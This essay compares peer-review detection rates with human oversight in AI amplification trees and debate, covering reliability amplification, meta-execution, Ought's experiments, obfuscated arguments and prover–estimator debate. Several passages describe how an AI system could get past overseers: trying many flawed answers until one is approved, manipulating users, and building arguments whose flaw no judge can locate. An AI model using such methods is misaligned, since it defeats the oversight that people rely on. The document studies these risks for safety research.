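| Screening of the literature | Share of published papers with a recognisable fault | Number submitted is unknown; detectors make mistakes | Nonsense is very rare, but ordinary mistakes are common |
| Fraud inquiry | What evidence of fraud existed and who could see it | Undiscovered frauds are missing; investigators have hindsight | Carlisle's work on patient data also suggests that manuscripts reveal little invented data |

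Published nonsense may be rare because few authors submit it, so its rarity is consistent with the low detection rates in the trials. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. That is 1.3% (95% interval about 0.2% to 7%, if the reviews were independent), far below the roughly 30% in the BMJ trial. Machine-learning reviewers may be less thorough than medical reviewers, or the flaw may have been harder to find.

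### A study that would settle more

A better study would compare original and flawed versions of the same papers. Researchers would take real submissions from several fields, with the authors' consent, and ask specialists to search them at length for existing mistakes. They would then add one serious flaw, visible in the main text, to a copy of each paper. Each reviewer would receive one version at random, without knowing which. Editors, who also wouldn't know, would decide on every paper, and the researchers would stop the flawed versions from being published.

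Sending out both flawed copies and originals for review would give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, and acceptance rates for both versions. If at least two reviewers read each flawed copy, the researchers could also check whether reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. To distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 20% with 80% probability, they would need about 290 independent reviews at each rate. To distinguish acceptance rates of 25% and 15%, they would need about 250 papers in each group. To test how much the data help reviewers, they could add a third version with invented results and give the data file to only half of its reviewers.

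A large conference could do this. ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, and its organisers randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to different rules on the use of language models. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the responding reviewers under a complete ban said they had used a language model anyway. A new trial would have to record such use, because otherwise it might measure a model's detection rate instead of a person's.

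Publishers could fill the other main gap without a trial. They have both the manuscripts they rejected and those they published, so they could run the same detector over both and have people check the results. Comparing the acceptance rates of papers with and without the fault would show whether review filters it out, though not whether the referees noticed it.

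## How journal referees differ from overseers in an amplification tree

In the main medical trials, referees missed about 70% of the major errors researchers had planted. If the overseers in an amplification tree miss wrong sub-answers at least that often, many flaws will reach the top.

In the earlier tree of seven nodes that each err 10% of the time, the final answer is wrong 52% of the time if nobody catches a mistake. If whoever receives a wrong sub-answer notices 30% of the time and can then get a correct one, the final answer is still wrong 42% of the time. With the 86% detection rate of Chauvin's novices, who used a checklist, it would be wrong only 17% of the time, mostly because of mistakes by the person at the top. The tree's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether overseers catch mistakes about as often as the BMJ's referees or as often as those novices.

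### How the tree is meant to work

Paul Christiano devised HCH to describe precisely what a person would conclude with far more time to think. HCH is an idealised tree that nobody can build, so Christiano and colleagues train a model to approximate it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on related schemes, explained that each round of training adds a level to the tree. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can delegate to the first model, and so on.

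To save labour, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate the person's part, choosing sub-questions and combining the answers. Their five toy tasks required 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a problem, whereas learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more human decisions, but if a similar number were enough, overseers could give each decision much more care than a volunteer referee gives a manuscript.

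Their experiments also avoided the errors that referees make. Questions at the bottom of the tree, such as whether a link joins two points in a network, automatically received correct answers. The hand-coded procedure that stood in for the person could test some of the sub-answers. If a sub-answer named a point as the first step on the shortest path, the procedure checked that a link led there and gave up on the question if none did. A person given an estimate of a railway's cost can't check it this way.

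Christiano recognised that errors accumulate when a tree combines many judgments. His remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is to have three copies discuss a question, propose an answer each and vote. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability ε, and two sound copies always outvote a bad one, the group fails with probability

3ε² − 2ε³.

An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and a rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. But if the sound copies can't tell good answers from bad ones and the group picks at random, the error rate doesn't fall. The copies must also be roughly equal in ability, since a bad copy that is much cleverer than the other two could mislead them.

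Voting makes the result worse on any question that most copies get wrong. Similarly, an editor who acts only when two of three referees agree misses most of the real errors. Discussion might prevent this, because a copy that has found the error can show it to the others, and recognising an error is usually easier than finding it. The medical trials could not test this because their reviewers worked alone.

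### Advantages over referees

Overseers would probably do the job in paid working time, which should help somewhat, though the evidence is thin. BMJ reviewers spent less time on their third test paper than on the first two but did not find fewer errors. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges, they first hired judges through an online platform and got poor judgments, partly because people weren't paying attention. They then accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a test of attention and critical reasoning. Who the overseers are and how they use their time seem to matter at least as much as whether they are paid for it.

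A larger advantage is that a node may only have to answer a narrow question, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, while a journal asks its referees to judge a paper's originality, importance, clarity and correctness all at once. Chauvin's novices caught far more omissions than the usual reviewers because they had narrow questions, although they also raised more false alarms. However, the person one level up in the tree has to think of the right question, and may never have heard of the problem.

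Overseers could also demand evidence that referees seldom see. Carlisle found false data far more often once his journal routinely requested patient records from many authors. Overseers can ask a model as many follow-up questions as their budget allows, but if a trial's patients never existed, having more copies of the model read the manuscript won't reveal this. Overseers therefore have an advantage only if the tree's designers connect its lowest nodes to records, or to experiments or programs that somebody can run.

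Referees normally assume that authors are honest. Developers could tell overseers not to assume this, but a general warning may achieve little. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who knew they were in a study reported about as many errors as those who didn't know, though nobody had told them to suspect fraud. Carlisle's suspicion was useful because it led him to sort spreadsheets and look for repeated numbers. Without such a procedure, distrust could mainly produce false alarms.

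### Disadvantages

Baxt and the other experimenters chose errors to measure what reviewers notice, whereas an AI system's answers may have been selected because overseers approved of them. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of flawed answers, and a system tries 50 different flawed answers to the same question. If each answer's chance of being caught is independent, at least one gets through 92% of the time. If training then rewards that answer, the overseer's correct rejections of the others have only helped the system find it.

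The strength of this pressure depends on the training method. Christiano and colleagues trained their models to imitate the tree's answers, which rewards a model for matching those answers rather than for winning approval. But they suspect that many applications would use the tree's judgments as a reward for the model to maximise, and they warn that a system trained hard to raise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate the users. The closest precedent in publishing is the grievance-studies project, whose authors used reviewers' advice to make their hoaxes more convincing. They wrote 20 papers in ten months, while a training run can involve millions of attempts. The pressure from that many attempts could outweigh every advantage overseers have, though nobody has measured it on the same scale as the referee trials.

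Copies of one person also vary less than a group of referees, so an extra copy may add as little as Litvak's repeated runs of one model did. Copies in a tree would vary a little more than those runs, because they read different passages and answer different questions. But if the person doesn't know that a drug slows the pulse, none of the copies will know it either.

Developers could reduce this problem by replacing the single person with a team that has software and outside specialists, but they would lose some of the benefits of copies. As Christiano and colleagues point out, copies trained only to answer the question in front of them have no rival interests or office politics. This is an advantage because such pressures can make it risky to report misconduct, as it was for the young researchers at Tilburg who reported Stapel.

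Readers can also correct a paper after it is published, and they helped to expose both Schön and the dog-park paper. But an overseer's judgment may become one of thousands of training examples that nobody reads again. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way. Meanwhile, later rounds of training can build on an early mistake. Developers could store the trees and have people audit a sample, but that would cost money. They could also wait to see how the answers work out in practice, but it could take ten years to learn whether a transit system was a good idea.

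### Missing a flaw and being led astray

A referee who misses a flaw does not make the paper worse. An overseer can miss flaws too, but can also accept an argument that leads to harmful instructions and pass that argument on to other nodes. An overseer could find every arithmetic error in a plan and still approve it because of flattery, a threat or a clever moral argument.

Referee studies contain almost no evidence about whether a manuscript can change what its reviewer wants. Baxt, Godlee and Schroter counted the errors that reviewers caught, and none of them wrote a manuscript designed to have that effect. Emerson and Mahoney found that reviewers go easier on some conclusions than on others, but those reviewers were still trying to decide whether a paper was good. Even a completely misled referee could only give an editor bad advice. A detection rate, whether 30% or 90%, therefore doesn't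 show how easily overseers could be manipulated.

Christiano treats manipulation as a security problem. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, not by how often such inputs occur. An argument that would come up once in a billion ordinary questions can do harm every day if an adversary knows how to find it.

Christiano's proposed remedy is meta-execution, in which no copy looks at the whole input. One copy might read a single sentence, while the copy above it asks what the sentence asserts without seeing its words. A speech that would sway anyone who heard it would reach each copy only in small pieces or as answers to questions. Christiano calls the general aim security amplification, because each round should make a harmful input harder to find. He later concluded that meta-execution cannot achieve this by itself, though he still thought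 the basic approach plausible. One objection is that copies following simple, harmless-looking instructions can together carry out any computation, including a harmful one that none of them recognises.

Some ordinary errors are also harder to catch when no copy sees the whole input, because finding them requires comparing distant passages.

### Splitting up the migraine manuscript

Baxt's manuscript about propranolol for migraine shows how this could happen. Suppose the person at the top of a tree wants to know whether the trial shows that the drug relieves migraine, and gives each copy one sub-question and the passage that seems relevant. The flaws in the table are invented except for the last, an unsupported conclusion that was in Baxt's manuscript and that most of his reviewers missed.

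| Sub-question | What the copy reads | Flaw | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the researchers assign patients? | One paragraph of the methods | Doctors chose who got the drug | Found, because the paragraph states it |
| Do the patient numbers add up? | Enrolment figures and results table | Four patients are missing | Found by subtraction |
| Did the nurses know who got the drug? | The paragraph on blinding | Another paragraph has nurses taking each patient's pulse, which propranolol slows | Missed |
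| Did the drug reduce pain? | The results | The methods name pain after two hours as the main measure, but the results give pain after 30 minutes | Missed |
| Do the results support the conclusion? | Results table and conclusion | They do not | Probably found, if the copy sees the originals |

The first two errors become easier to catch than they were for Baxt's referees, who had to notice them while reading everything else. The unsupported conclusion should become easier to catch too, provided one copy reads both passages. But if the person at the top sees only a summary such as "pain fell in the treated group", the conclusion may look well supported.

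The person at the top misses the third and fourth flaws because each copy answers its question correctly. One copy reports that neither patients nor nurses were told who received the drug, and another reports that pain fell. Both answers are reassuring, so the person at the top has no reason to ask about pulses or when the measurements were taken. A referee reading the whole manuscript might also have missed these flaws, but could at least see both halves of each contradiction.

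A more careful person could ask copies to compare every passage with every other. A manuscript with 20 passages has 190 pairs, which a model could easily read. False alarms are the bigger problem. If each comparison wrongly reports a contradiction 1% of the time, a sound manuscript will receive at least one false alarm 85% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰). Somebody would have to investigate these, often by reading much of the manuscript. Some flaws also depend on three passages together, and 20 passages form 1,140 sets of three.

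The person can also write sub-questions that connect the right passages, such as "For each measure named in the methods, where is its result?" COBPeer's instructions on switched outcomes worked this way. This works well for known types of error in a familiar kind of document, but an overseer judging a new kind of plan would have no list of known error types to work from.

### Ought's experiments

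Ought, a research organisation, tested with human participants whether splitting up a judgment helps. Ought (2019) reported that its experiments had moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. More than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on them, and judges read only 650 characters at a time. Ought was also exploring whether language models could do the splitting, but they reached only 30% accuracy on a test of complex questions. Current models would presumably do much better, which would make larger trees practical.

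In an experiment described by Ought (2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. For each claim, one expert built an argument from sub-claims and short quotations, and another supplied quotations meant to rebut it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the film review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the claim passed only if all its steps did.

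The table shows two of the rules the researchers tried for combining the judges' estimates on the 49 claims whose arguments had sub-claims. Of these claims, 25 were false and 24 were true.

| Rule for accepting a step | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
| The 1st-percentile estimate is above 23% | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

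Under the first rule, the judges rejected 64% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second rule worked much better, but Ought chose it after seeing the results, and small changes to the rule greatly changed its accuracy. With so few judges per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate anybody gave. One very sceptical judge could therefore get almost any claim rejected, much as an editor might reject every paper that any referee criticised.

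Ought also looked at why nine false claims passed under the first rule. In eight cases, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited about its politics. He was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The expert opposing the claim could not explain this gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

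Other false claims passed because the context needed to refute them was spread through the text. One such claim was that a film's activists were in high school. Two quotations describing them as "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Details elsewhere showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. The migraine manuscript's pulse measurements posed the same problem, but this text was only about a page long.

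Longer arguments could cause more false alarms. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if half of the true claims failed and steps failed independently, about 15% of sound steps failed. At that rate, a true claim with 20 sound steps would pass only 4% of the time. Ought hoped that more levels would improve accuracy, because each step could be simpler. They may, but the data showed no significant difference between arguments with sub-claims and arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim.

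The experiment's baseline was people who saw only the claim, and they did no better than chance. No judges read the whole film review in the same total time, so the experiment suggests that splitting up an argument can be better than guessing, but not that it is better than ordinary reading. Each claim took about 32 judgments, and one person could have read the review in a few minutes. The purpose, though, was to learn about texts too long for anyone to read.

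### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran into a more fundamental problem in their debate experiments, in which people argued about physics questions before judges who could not answer them unaided. A debater defending a wrong answer could often argue for it in many plausible steps, so that even an expert opponent knew that one was false but not which. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Rohin Shah explains that the judge cannot tell who is right, because the honest debater can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

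Such an argument is easy to construct in logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems 50% likely and that nobody present can settle, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

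Spot checks are almost useless for catching a single false step. A judge who checks 50 of 1,000 steps at random will find it only 5% of the time. Spot checks work much better if the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If it would be false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 50 checks would expose a false conclusion at least 99.5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if they can check enough of it to find a single flaw, or if it holds unless many steps are wrong. They doubted that arguments of either kind could justify many important decisions.

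Similarly, in an amplification tree, a person may split a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer reliably, and the result may look just like a good decomposition. The person at the top can't tell a bad decomposition from a good one without expanding the whole tree. Referee studies may make bad decompositions seem easier to catch than they are, because a competent reader could find Baxt's errors. In a tree, even a diligent, well-paid and suspicious reader could have no idea where to look.

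The evidence for obfuscated arguments comes from a small number of human debates, mostly about physics. Barnes acknowledged that the group had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. It is also unclear how often an AI system would produce such arguments without anyone intending it. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed that the problem also affects amplification but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. He thought techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it.

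### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere proposed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

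An estimator that can detect only that one of 1,000 steps is wrong can assign each step a small probability of error. To win, a dishonest prover has to show that one of these estimates is off, which requires some information about where the flaw is. The prover can therefore no longer win by relying on a flaw that neither side can find.

The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. One assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is not stable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9%, and the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold falls to 37%. An honest prover with only such a chain could lose even though its claim is true.

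Prover–estimator debate therefore protects against false claims at the risk of rejecting some true ones, which is sensible when a false answer could do serious harm. One critic admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split up questions. A defender replied that obfuscation might still prevent people from establishing some true claims but should no longer get false ones accepted, and that many people had not known this. Both have a point, because the proof does not show how many important truths have stable arguments. If few do, the method would protect overseers from one kind of deception but let them approve few important truths.

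The method still relies on human judgment where the debate ends. Hilton and Irving address that weakness in separate work on arguments that still hold when some human answers are wrong, but no one has tested either approach in a human trial comparable to Baxt's or Schroter's.

### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's doubts

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification needs only a small gain at each step. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, a model can learn from the group and the next round can start from a higher level. Human organisations often do much better than their individual members, despite their quarrels. Peer review provides some support for this argument, since checklists, statistical reviewers and access to data all helped people catch problems that ordinary referees missed.

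Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the sceptical view in an essay published by MIRI, an AI safety organisation. He could not find any concrete arrangement in which all parts of Christiano's scheme would work at once. When Christiano answered one objection, the answer seemed to him to make other difficulties worse, and he considered these difficulties severe. For example, hiding text from copies protects them but can leave them with too little to find contradictions. This is the kind of conflict that worried Yudkowsky, though he may not have had this one in mind.

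Christiano has stated what would have to be true for the gains to outrun the losses. Suppose a round of amplification adds Δ′ to a system's ability but multiplies its error rate by *R*′, and a round of voting or similar correction divides the error rate by *R* but costs Δ in ability. The two can be combined to improve both ability and reliability if

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

For example, if each round of amplification adds three units of ability and triples the error rate, and each round of correction removes two units and divides the error rate by nine, then two rounds of amplification and one of correction add four units of ability and leave the error rate unchanged. If correction instead removes four units and divides the error rate by only three, one round of each leaves the error rate unchanged but lowers ability by one unit.

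Christiano considered it plausible, but far from certain, that some method would satisfy this condition. That depends heavily on whether copies make the same mistakes. If they do, voting hardly reduces the error rate, *R* is close to 1, and the right-hand side becomes so large that almost any gain in ability would be too small. Nobody has measured *R* for copies of one person. Data on referees can't provide the figure, because even referees who trained together differ more than copies would.
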